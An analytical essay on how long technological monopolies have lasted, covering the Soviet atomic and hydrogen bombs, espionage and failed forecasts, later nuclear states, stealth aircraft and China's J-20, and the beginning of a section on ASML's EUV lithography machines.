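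About 200 German specialists also went to work in the Soviet Union, some of them on uranium enrichment. The most useful was probably Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist who had made uranium metal for the German project and helped to make it for the Soviet one. After the 1949 test he became the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour. Like Colbert and Du Paquier, the Soviet Union had hired or seized people who already knew part of the work, but they came from Germany, whose own project had failed, rather than from the United States, which led the field.

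The Soviet Union got American technical information through spies. Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he presented it as suggestions for promising research, and they admired what they took to be his remarkable intuition.

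### How much time espionage saved

Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by between one and two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), a New Zealand newspaper report. This seems to have been the first public estimate by a senior American official. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that grew out of the Manhattan Project, later cited estimates that the Western spies together had saved the Soviet Union about two years. Carnegie Quarterly reports that Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. By that estimate, intelligence saved between sixteen months and a little over three years.

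These figures overlap but measure slightly different things. Dean considered only one spy and had no access to Soviet records. Holloway considered all the intelligence, and he had interviewed several leading Soviet scientists and seen documents from their institutes. His estimate deserves more weight, although it is still a guess about something that never happened.

The saving was probably not much larger, because a stolen design brings a test forward only if the design would otherwise have been the last thing ready. The Soviet project was short of uranium and then of plutonium for most of its four years, so its physicists would have had much of that time to work out their own design. Khariton and a colleague had already made the basic calculations for an explosive chain reaction by 1941. But the intelligence covered more than the bomb's design. Fuchs warned the Soviet scientists about an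 awkward property of plutonium before they had any to test, and Kurchatov wrote that stolen information let them skip many laborious stages of research.

Some Americans went to the other extreme and denied that the Soviet Union had needed any help. In December 1949 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who had led the scientific side of the American investigation of Germany's nuclear project, told readers of the *New York Times* that the Russians had built their bomb without help from America or captured Germans. He was trying to correct a real tendency to underestimate Soviet science, but the Soviet Union had received both kinds of help. Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviets in January 1950.

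Without espionage, the monopoly would probably have lasted between five and a half and seven and a half years. Britain is a rough comparison. Its scientists had legitimately learned a great deal about the bomb by working on the Manhattan Project, but Britain did not test one until October 1952.

### The forecasts

Many well-informed people gave American officials forecasts of how long their monopoly would last. The table lists those reported by Gordin and Houghton, with the date each one implied for a Soviet bomb.

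| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee, scientists on the Manhattan Project | June 1945 | three or four years at most | 1948–49 |
| General Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | six years | 1951 |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | November 1945 | three years | 1948 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret | 1960–65 |
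| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | perhaps two years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | five years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | at least four years, possibly after 1970 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

Gordin points out that people with more access to secret information generally expected the monopoly to last longer, and were further from the truth. Groves, who knew more about the whole American project than anybody, told Congress that if his long estimate was wrong, the real figure might be even longer, at forty or fifty years. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". At a hearing in 1954 he admitted that this had been a bad guess.

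Groves's secret information was largely about the obstacles to building a bomb. He knew how much industry it required and how successful the uranium trust had been, which was so secret that most outside commentators could not take it into account. He also asked American manufacturers what they thought. In June 1945 the president of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford in 27 months, said that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, even with the basic plans. A vice-president of Union Carbide thought the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a uranium plant like the one at Oak Ridge without American knowledge. By 1948 Groves was telling the public that the Soviet Union would need more than a decade even if the United States had sent it every blueprint. He added that the blueprints for Oak Ridge alone weighed over 230 tons.

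Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet project, but he judged it by what the Soviet economy could do under normal conditions. Stalin was prepared to sacrifice nearly everything else to the bomb. Groves also knew more than most people about Soviet espionage, but Gordin finds no sign that he allowed for it.

The physicists who gave shorter estimates had met leading Soviet physicists before the war and respected them. They thought of the bomb mainly as a physics problem, and the physics was the part the Soviet Union could solve quickly. Their estimates were closer to the right date partly because two errors offset each other. They underestimated the industrial problems, but they also failed to anticipate how much effort Stalin would put into the bomb.

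The accuracy of forecasts about the Soviet bomb depended on the kind of secret knowledge forecasters had, not just the amount. The Franck committee came closest, although its members had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in September 1945 some 300 scientists at Los Alamos also thought another country could have a bomb within a few years. Some short forecasts were too early. The dates Vandenberg and Langmuir had given passed without a Soviet test, and within six months Vandenberg had changed his estimate to no more than five years.

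Institutions had reasons to prefer certain estimates of how long the monopoly would last. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon. The Navy, which had reason to fear that such weapons would make it less important, gave a longer estimate. Many of the scientists who warned of a short monopoly also wanted international control of atomic energy, and Houghton argues that their support for it alienated the officials they were trying to persuade.

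Other Americans doubted that a dictatorship could manage such advanced science. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, argued in 1949 that Soviet rigidity made the country bad at pioneering work. His argument had some basis, since Stalin's government had wrecked Soviet genetics for ideological reasons. But the first Soviet bomb was not pioneering work, because the Americans had already shown that a bomb was possible and spies had supplied the design.

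### Why the CIA's estimate got worse

The official estimates traced in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) became more precise but less accurate with more analysis. In October 1946 intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953, and by July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date. They repeated that date on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

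The analysts relied heavily on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium. But they also had a January 1947 report from sources at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States made only three to five tons a year. The only plausible reason to want so much was to produce uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making as much as 60 tons of the metal a month.

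Soviet miners were already working uranium deposits in the Urals that surveys had missed, but CIA analysts believed that the uranium monopoly was working and that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore. They therefore rejected good evidence that the monopoly was failing.

Soviet secrecy also made forecasting harder. According to Gordin, the CIA had no agents in the Soviet Union, and almost all the agents it later dropped in by air were arrested and shot. Soviet statements were no help either. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the atomic bomb had long ceased to be a secret. Soviet intelligence did have the design, but the Soviet bomb was still almost two years away.

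### Five years from when?

By 1948 many forecasters had settled on about five years for a Soviet bomb, but they counted from different dates. Bethe and Seitz counted from 1946. The CIA gave two dates, mid-1950 (five years after the first American test) and mid-1953 (five years after the forecast). People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, so the date they were predicting had moved back by four years.

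The forecasters also disagreed, often without noticing, about whether having the bomb meant knowing how to make one, having a working reactor, exploding a test device, or having enough bombs and aircraft to attack the United States. In 1946 the CIA at least distinguished some of these stages, predicting that production would begin between 1950 and 1953 and that a stockpile would exist by 1956.

When Bush wrote in his book that there might be quite a few years left, he meant before the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear stocks of comparable size. Holloway thinks the Soviet stock was only about a tenth of the American one in 1954. If so, Bush was right about the stocks, although his book's confidence in American science looked bad after the Soviet test. Houghton, however, treats the book as another example of an American underestimating the Soviet Union.

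The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, took advantage of the same ambiguity. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* quotes him telling Congress a few weeks after the test, "I don't think we were taken by surprise". Hillenkoetter was comparing the test with the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, which was less than a year after the actual test. The date the agency had called probable was almost four years after it.

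### The hydrogen bomb

Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, get much of their energy from fusing light atoms. Designers can increase the power of the two-stage type almost without limit. The United States tested the first of this type in November 1952, and it exploded with the force of about ten million tons of TNT, hundreds of times that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, a "scant nine months" after the American test, according to the CIA's historians, quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But the Soviet device was a different type, with a yield equivalent to about 400,000 tons of TNT, and its designers could not scale it up in the same way. They first tested a two-stage weapon in November 1955, with a yield of 1.6 million tons.

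The American thermonuclear monopoly lasted nine months if it ended with the first Soviet bomb that used fusion, or three years if it ended with the first Soviet two-stage weapon. The longer figure is the better comparison, because the United States already had a two-stage weapon in 1952.

The American monopoly on two-stage hydrogen bombs lasted about three years. It was shorter than the monopoly on the fission bomb, mainly because the Soviet Union started work sooner. President Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, and Stalin signed decrees for a Soviet one within about a month. The United States then took less than three years to test a two-stage weapon, and the Soviet Union took almost six. Stalin had not begun the fission bomb project in earnest until the Americans had finished theirs.

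Espionage probably helped much less this time. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American hydrogen bomb ideas from 1946, and one Soviet group studied them. Andrei Sakharov, who had the main idea for the 1953 weapon, belonged to a group that did not receive this intelligence. Holloway also cites a letter that the project's leaders sent to the Soviet government just before the 1955 test. They wrote that they didn't know whether the Americans had found the same principle, but thought it likely from the size of the American explosions.

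Holloway concludes that Soviet scientists found the two-stage design themselves, though not entirely independently, because they knew that the Americans had something very powerful. European porcelain makers were in a similar position, with a finished bowl to copy but no recipe. The Soviet designers had even less to go on, since they could observe only the aftermath of an explosion.

### The later nuclear states

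The table gives each state's first tests and how long they came after the American ones. The fission dates are from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The Chinese and French thermonuclear dates appear in Giant Bomb's *Weapon Facts*, a hobbyist's list on a video-game site, but the dates are not controversial.

The table mostly times each state's weapons programme from when the country's top leader authorised it, a rule the political scientists Jo and Gartzke use. The starting years from Britain onwards are the ones historians commonly give, and some are disputed.

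| State | First fission test | Years after US | Length of own programme in years | First two-stage test | Years after US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | – | about 3.5 | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 | 4 (from 1945) or 7 (from 1942) | November 1955 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 | about 6 (from 1947) | 1957 | about 5 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 | about 5 (from 1954) | 24 August 1968 | 15.8 |
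| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 | about 10 (from 1955) | 17 June 1967 | 14.6 |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 28.8 | about 10 (from 1964) | claimed May 1998, disputed | 45.5 |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | 52.9 | about 26 (from 1972) | none | – |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | 61.2 | uncertain | claimed September 2017, unconfirmed | 64.8 |
| Israel | undeclared, possibly 1979 | weapon by about 1967, 22 years | uncertain | unknown | – |
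| South Africa | none confirmed | uncertain | uncertain | none known | – |

Israel has never declared its weapons, but Bunk, an American history site, says it crossed the nuclear threshold in 1967. In 1979 an American satellite detected a flash over the southern oceans. The Arms Control Association says there is strong evidence that the flash was from an Israeli test with South African help, although no government has officially confirmed this. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them.

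How long India took to build a bomb depends on the starting date. Indian scientists had already been preparing for years when Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test in about 1972. Counting only from her approval would make India's project the fastest ever, but the earlier work means it is not a real exception to Gordin's observation that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

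### Why later states took longer

Later states' first tests came further and further behind Trinity, the first American test, even though these states knew from the start that a bomb would work and each could read more about nuclear physics and engineering than the one before. Much of this is because they started late. France began about nine years after Trinity and then took about five years. China began at almost the same time as France and took about ten. Britain began only a year and a half after Trinity, so it spent nearly all of its lag developing the bomb.

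A country's motive often determined when it started its programme. Stalin saw the American bomb as a threat he had to answer immediately. Other governments wanted a bomb only when they lost confidence in an ally or saw a neighbour acquire one. Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India, and first tested a bomb 15 days after India's tests of May 1998. That was too little time to build one, so Pakistan must already have had a bomb and been waiting for a political reason to test it. Its lag of almost 53 years behind the United States is therefore a poor guide to when it learned to make one.

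Resources explain more of the difference in how long the programmes took. Few countries could put hundreds of thousands of people to work on a bomb, and none of the later programmes came close to the size of the Soviet one. Buying equipment abroad could make up for a weak industry, but it also exposed a programme to export controls and pressure from the great powers. China relied on Soviet help until Moscow withdrew it in about 1960.

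A country that was late to the fission bomb could still develop a hydrogen bomb quickly. China tested a two-stage thermonuclear weapon two years and eight months after its first fission test, compared with more than six years for the Soviet Union, more than seven for the United States and eight and a half for France. China tested its weapon before France did, despite having tested its first fission bomb almost five years later. Every country knew by then that a hydrogen bomb was possible, so China's speed must owe a good deal to the priority it gave the work.

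Treaties cannot explain the French and Chinese lags. Scientific American notes that both countries refused to sign the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which prohibits transferring nuclear weapons technology to states without such weapons, opened for signature only in 1968, after both had tested. India, Israel and Pakistan did not join it. Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence because it had no effective way to check what states were doing.

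Treaties and pressure probably had more effect on countries that never tested a bomb. American pressure helped stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, both of which depended on the United States for protection. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts about 31 countries that at least explored building a bomb. Of these, seventeen started a weapons programme, and ten of those acquired deliverable weapons.

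The other seven programmes ended without a bomb. An average of the lags in the table would leave them out and so make success look more certain than it was. But many of the seven stopped because their governments changed their minds or gave in to pressure, so they are not good evidence that a country with Stalin's determination and resources would have failed too.

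## How long only the United States had stealth aircraft

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but it never flew a stealth aircraft. The first American one flew in 1977, and more than thirty years passed before Russia or China flew their own. A lack of theory cannot have held them back, because a Soviet physicist had published an important part of the theory in Moscow in 1962.

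### How an aircraft avoids radar

Stealth aircraft are harder to detect than other aircraft, but sensors can still find them at short range, so engineers call them "low-observable." Most of the effect comes from the aircraft's shape. Radar detects the radio waves that an aircraft reflects, so designers angle its surfaces and edges to send the waves away from the radar. Coatings absorb some of the waves that would still return. Designers also shield and cool the engine exhaust to hide it from infrared sensors, and pilots limit their use of radar and radio because an enemy can track an aircraft by its transmissions.

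An aircraft's radar reflection has to shrink enormously for stealth to be worthwhile, because an aircraft that reflects a ten-thousandth as much can still be detected at a tenth of the distance. Three loose screws standing less than an eighth of an inch (3 mm) above the surface are enough to compromise an aircraft's stealth, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019).

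Designers therefore needed to predict an aircraft's radar reflection before they built it. Existing methods could calculate the reflection from a flat panel but were poor at calculating the scattering from its edges. Edge scattering hardly matters on an ordinary aircraft, but when the panels deflect most of the waves away from the radar, much of the remaining reflection comes from the edges. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev showed how to correct the calculations for edge scattering in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, which the US Air Force translated in 1971 without classifying it.

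In a passage from his memoirs quoted in Greenspun's *History of Stealth Aircraft* (2016), Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret development division, the Skunk Works, recalled that the mathematician Denys Overholser brought him the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" in April 1975. Overholser had found it in Ufimtsev's long, dense text. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* concludes that Russian science invented stealth.

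Ufimtsev's theory helped engineers calculate how much radar a given shape would reflect, but they still had to find a shape that could fly. Lockheed's first designs consisted of flat panels, which were easier to calculate than curves but terrible aerodynamically. Kelly Johnson, the most celebrated designer at the Skunk Works, thought the aircraft would never get off the ground. It flew only because a computer constantly adjusted the controls, using software that drew on more than twenty years of earlier work. The Soviet authorities presumably saw little military value in Ufimtsev's theory, since they had let him publish it.

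### The dates

Lockheed began designing Have Blue, its experimental stealth aircraft, in 1975 and flew it in 1977. In *The Development and Application of Aircraft Radar Cross Section Prediction Methodology*, Aronstein calls Have Blue the first piloted aircraft with a radar reflection low enough to matter in combat. The F-117, an attack aircraft based on it, entered service in 1983.

Other governments soon knew that stealth was possible. In August 1980 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could make aircraft much harder to detect. The Pentagon did not reveal the F-117 itself until November 1988.

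In the table, the dates for Have Blue and the F-117's entry into service come from Aronstein, and the dates when the F-22 and J-20 entered service come from the Gillis. The other dates are the ones usually given.

| Aircraft | Country | First flight | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue | United States | December 1977 | experimental only |
| F-117 attack aircraft | United States | June 1981 | 1983 |
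| B-2 bomber | United States | July 1989 | 1997 |
| F-22 fighter | United States | September 1990 (prototype) | 2005 |
| Su-57 fighter | Russia | January 2010 (prototype) | December 2020 |
| J-20 fighter | China | January 2011 (prototype) | 2017 |
| J-35 fighter | China | October 2012 (early prototype) | about 2025 |

Andrea and Mauro Gilli write that China tested the J-20 in 2010, but most accounts date its first flight to January 2011. The difference hardly affects the intervals between American and Chinese stealth aircraft.

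| Technology | Rival | First-success interval in years | Service interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stealth aircraft | Russia | 32 | 37 |
| Any stealth aircraft | China | 33 | 34 |
| Stealth fighter, from the F-22 | Russia | 19 | 15 |
| Stealth fighter, from the F-22 | China | 20 | 12 |

China therefore trailed the United States by much less in stealth fighters than in stealth aircraft as a whole. It went straight to a fighter while the Americans were still developing theirs, instead of first copying the F-117 and then the B-2.

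A well-informed American forecast overestimated how long China would take, as had happened with the Soviet bomb. In a speech in July 2009, the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that China would probably have no fifth-generation fighters by 2020. "Fifth-generation" is the usual label for stealth fighters with advanced sensors, such as the F-22. China announced the same year that its J-20 would be operational between 2017 and 2019, according to the Mitchell Institute (2022), and it was.

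As of September 2025, the United States was still the only country known to have flown a stealth bomber, 36 years after it first flew one. China's air force confirmed in 2016 that it was developing a new long-range bomber, usually called the H-20, but it did not show one at the large military parade in Beijing in September 2025.

### Do the rivals' fighters count?

These intervals assume that Russia's Su-57 and China's J-20 are stealth aircraft. An Asia Times commentary concludes that neither country has a true stealth aircraft yet. It dismisses Russian stealth almost entirely and ranks China far behind the United States. By contrast, The National Interest's *China's J-20 Fighter Is Now a 'Clear Threat' to the F-22 Raptor* claims that the J-20 has nearly caught up with the F-22 and has passed through Taiwan's air defences unnoticed.

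Outsiders can't settle the question. Governments keep their aircraft's radar reflections secret, and a single figure would not be enough because the reflection changes with the viewing angle and the radar's frequency. An aircraft can be very hard to detect from the front but fairly easy from behind. Nobody outside China knows how well the J-20's coatings survive months of routine flying, or how well its software combines the information from its sensors.

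The Asia Times commentary also argues that American engineers know their designs work because the F-117 flew over Baghdad and the B-2 over Kosovo, while Russia and China have no realistic way to test theirs. This is partly right but overstated, because China can fly J-20s against the radars of the S-400 air-defence system it bought from Russia, though not against the latest American radars.

More specifically, the Gillis criticize the J-20 for poorly shaped areas on its sides and rear, and for its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which increase its radar reflection from the front. The J-20's engines were its most obvious weakness. China spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. At the Zhuhai air show in 2018, three of the four J-20s on display used Russian engines.

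Some of this evidence is out of date. J-20s at the 2021 Zhuhai show flew with Chinese engines, and China has since produced the aircraft in large numbers. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a different criticism, from a US Air Force analysis in June 2026. Major Derek Ecklebe argued that American success came from using stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign, and that China wrongly credits it to advanced technology. Trimble's *U.S. Air Force Expert Challenges China’s Stealth Strategy* reports that Ecklebe compared this to buying an expensive golf club to fix a bad swing. An air force has an obvious interest in believing that its skill matters more than its equipment. But even if Ecklebe is right about how China uses stealth aircraft, that doesn't show that China can't build them.

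China's J-20 probably ended the American monopoly on making stealth aircraft, though American ones may still be better. The evidence that Russia's Su-57 is stealthy is weaker, and Russia has built far fewer of them than China has of the J-20.

### What China could learn from leaks

In March 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117, and Andrea and Mauro Gilli write that China obtained the wreck. Chinese engineers could have analysed the coating and seen how Lockheed joined and sealed the panels. They would have learned much less about the flight software or how to manufacture the parts. The F-117 was also a flat-panelled design from the 1970s, and American engineers had long since learned to calculate how curved surfaces reflect radar.

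Noshir Gowadia, who had worked on the B-2's propulsion system, was more useful than wreckage because he could explain what he knew. In 2010 an American jury convicted him of helping China design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. The same principles could apply to an aircraft, but the Gillis name the rear of the J-20 as one of its less stealthy areas, so there is no clear sign that the J-20 benefited.

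Hackers took much more. According to Gillis, intrusions in 2007, 2009 and 2011 gave China about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had lived in Canada, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal military aircraft data. He had helped them choose which people and files to target. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* argues that his correspondence and the timing of changes to the J-20 suggest that China used Lockheed's designs, but adds that Pentagon and aviation experts still disagree.

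The stolen files could have helped the J-20 only to a limited extent. China began the programme in the late 1990s and flew the first prototype in January 2011, so it must have settled the basic shape before the last of the thefts. The files could still have helped China correct details, choose materials or avoid dead ends. They may have mattered more for the J-35, which came later. The EurAsian Times' *Clear Copy” Of F-35! U.S. Air Force Boss Speaks On China’s J-35A* reports that General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that anyone could put the J-35A beside the American F-35 and see where China got the blueprints. He may be right, but appearance alone is weak evidence, because engineers who want a fighter to deflect radar waves will tend to arrive at similar shapes.

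### Are complex weapons harder to copy?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that stolen designs help less than they once did because weapons have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each new part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible problems grows much faster than the number of parts.

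The Gillis argue that this makes copying harder in two ways. First, the copier needs much better laboratories, tools and engineers before it can use what it steals, and civilian factories no longer provide them. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce could move from cars to aircraft engines within a year, but modern military engines require a precision that few civilian manufacturers need.

Second, more of the knowledge is tacit, and no single person has all of it. Du Paquier got most of what he needed to make porcelain by hiring three men from Meissen. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so even a very senior defector could explain only a small part of the F-35.

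The Gillis test their argument by comparing the J-20 with German copies of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. *Dreadnought* combined heavy long-range guns with turbine engines and made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships. Its navy had known of the British concept since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, and its chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, obstructed research on turbines. Germany still had comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, against 2.45 per cent of British ones.

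China had more money, more foreign help and far more stolen information, but it took about twenty years from starting the J-20 to putting it into service, and the Gillis still judged it inferior to the F-22. They also argue that copying saved China little money, citing estimates of $100–120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, but those estimates imply 16 to 30 per cent. The price of each aircraft is also the wrong measure, because copying should mainly reduce the cost of development.

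The estimate of China's development time is more convincing, since the F-22 also took about twenty years. China seems to have had no obvious shortcut. By that measure, neither did the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb, since its crash programme took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. The American monopoly on the bomb was much shorter than the one on stealth aircraft partly because the first bomb took only three and a half years to build.

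The battleship is also an awkward comparison with stealth aircraft. Germany was new to building modern battleships but already had some of the best heavy industry in the world. Six inches of Krupp armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. China in the 1990s, by contrast, could design combat aircraft only at the level of Soviet models from the 1950s and 1960s. The German case may therefore show how quickly a country with strong industry can catch up, rather than how easy weapons were to copy in 1906.

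### The critics

The Gillis had named the political scientist Michael Horowitz among the scholars who thought military hardware was easy to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal later in 2019, in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues 2019), which also includes the Gillis' reply.

Robert Farley, another political scientist, argued in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the article neglected export controls, intellectual property law and the arms trade. On his account, China may have lagged partly because governments stopped companies from selling it what it needed, not only because the aircraft were complex.

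One of the Gillis' own examples supports Farley. An American spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Gillis treat this as proof that stolen information is not enough to copy a technology. In the 1980s, however, a Toshiba subsidiary broke export controls by selling the Soviet Union suitable machines. Complexity protected the propellers only as long as nobody sold the Soviets the tools. The same is true of advanced chips, whose makers depend on equipment from ASML and its suppliers.

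Access to foreign technology doesn't guarantee success either. Japan had an excellent electronics industry and decades of American help with weapons, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much. The Gillis also cite a study, commissioned by the US Air Force in 2017, which found that the United States itself would have to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after ending it. This is weaker evidence, since much of that money would presumably have gone on tools and suppliers rather than recovering lost skills.

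Farley also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the theory of stealth had been public since 1962 and that the United States was still unrivalled. But the theory being public for half a century is little evidence that stealth was hard to develop unless somebody was trying to use it.

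In The Washington Post, the Gillis acknowledged that stolen data helps most when a country is already almost able to build the weapon. If so, espionage should help China more as its industry improves, and the long delay before the J-20 is a poor guide to how long its next aircraft will take.

### The late start

China had no stealth fighter programme for about twenty of the 33 years between Have Blue and the J-20. It was poor, and its government gave missiles and warships priority over aircraft. Its military budget was $23 billion in 1991, about a tenth of its 2017 level. The Soviet Union had far more experience with combat aircraft but stayed committed to air defence and nuclear weapons. It collapsed in 1991, three years after the Pentagon revealed the F-117, and Russia then had little money for new aircraft. In about 2001, Russia began the programme that produced the Su-57, and it flew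 a prototype roughly nine years later.

The Gillis reject the idea that catching up depends mainly on will, because the Soviet Union had failed to match American military technology since the late 1970s. This argument is weak for stealth, since there is little evidence that the Soviet Union seriously tried to build a stealth aircraft, though it may be a good one for computers and electronics. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, treats resources as more important. It warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never could, because China's technology was improving as fast as its economy was growing.

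Low priority and difficulty are hard to separate fully, because governments are less likely to try something that looks too hard. But judging by the dates, the late start seems to explain most of the gap before the first Chinese flight, while difficulty seems to explain why the J-20 took another six or seven years to enter service, still with compromise engines. If a rival had started when Harold Brown announced stealth in 1980 and worked as fast as China later did, it would have flown a stealth aircraft in about 1993, some 15 years after Have Blue. It might well have needed longer, since it would have had weaker computers and no American networks to hack.

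## EUV lithography and China's attempt to copy it

Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced computer chips. It sells them for about $250 million each to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. China cannot buy them and has been trying hard to build its own since about 2019. EUV machines are a better test than stealth aircraft of the Gillis' argument that complexity protects modern technology, because China really wants the technology. It had a prototype by early 2025, but by December 2026 there was still no report that it had printed a working chip.

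### How the machine prints a chip

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) explains that chip factories print circuits much as a photographer prints a picture from a negative. They coat a silicon disc, the wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical. A machine then projects light onto the wafer using a mask that carries the circuit's pattern, and the light changes the chemical wherever it lands. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build up the circuit.

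Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that came before EUV use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that. But air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to work in a near-vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

To make the machine's light, a generator shoots 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber, each about 0.03 mm across. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to spread it out and then to turn it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma reaches about 200,000 °C and gives off EUV light. A large curved mirror, the collector, focuses this light at the point where it enters the rest of the machine. Stray tin would soon ruin the collector, so a flow of gas reacts with the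 tin and carries away the resulting compounds. According to Bits&Chips, a technology magazine, collectors now typically last well over a year.

Other mirrors then direct the light onto the mask, which in an EUV machine is also a mirror. A final set of mirrors shrinks the reflected image and projects it onto the wafer. Every mirror absorbs some light, so the source must be powerful. Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), ASML's own history of the technology, explains that a 250-watt source lets a machine print 125 wafers an hour. A much weaker source could print the same pattern, but too slowly for a factory to make money.

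### Who makes the parts

ASML itself makes only about 15 per cent of an EUV machine. VerWey counts 5,000 suppliers of 100,000 parts. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers. The German company TRUMPF makes the laser, and Cymer, an American company that ASML now owns, developed the light source. A chip factory also needs masks, light-sensitive chemicals and inspection equipment designed for EUV, and most of the companies that make these are Japanese or American.

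The mirrors are probably the hardest part to replace. They come from the German optics company Zeiss and take months to make. If one were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. ASML has no other supplier for some of them, and Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

A country that wants its own EUV machine has to copy Zeiss as well as ASML, because ASML buys the machine's mirrors from Zeiss. ASML's engineers can't teach a rival to make those mirrors, so hiring them is not enough.

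### Why ASML was the only one left

Researchers outside ASML invented EUV lithography. Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first images in the mid-1980s. When he presented them in 1986, his audience seemed unwilling to believe him. Bell Laboratories researchers proposed a similar technique to the US government the same year, and a reviewer replied that nobody would ever need to print such small features on silicon chips.

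The US Department of Energy kept EUV research going by funding it at its national laboratories, including the weapons laboratory at Livermore. In 1992 Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved another $200 million for the work. Researchers in Japan, the United States and Europe published much of what they learned in journals, conference papers and patents.

ASML started its own EUV programme only in 1997. It formed a European consortium with Zeiss and others the next year, and began working with the American consortium in 1999. In 2001 it assigned a small team to build a prototype. The first two prototypes went to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006, and in 2008 the one in New York made the first full-sized test chips.

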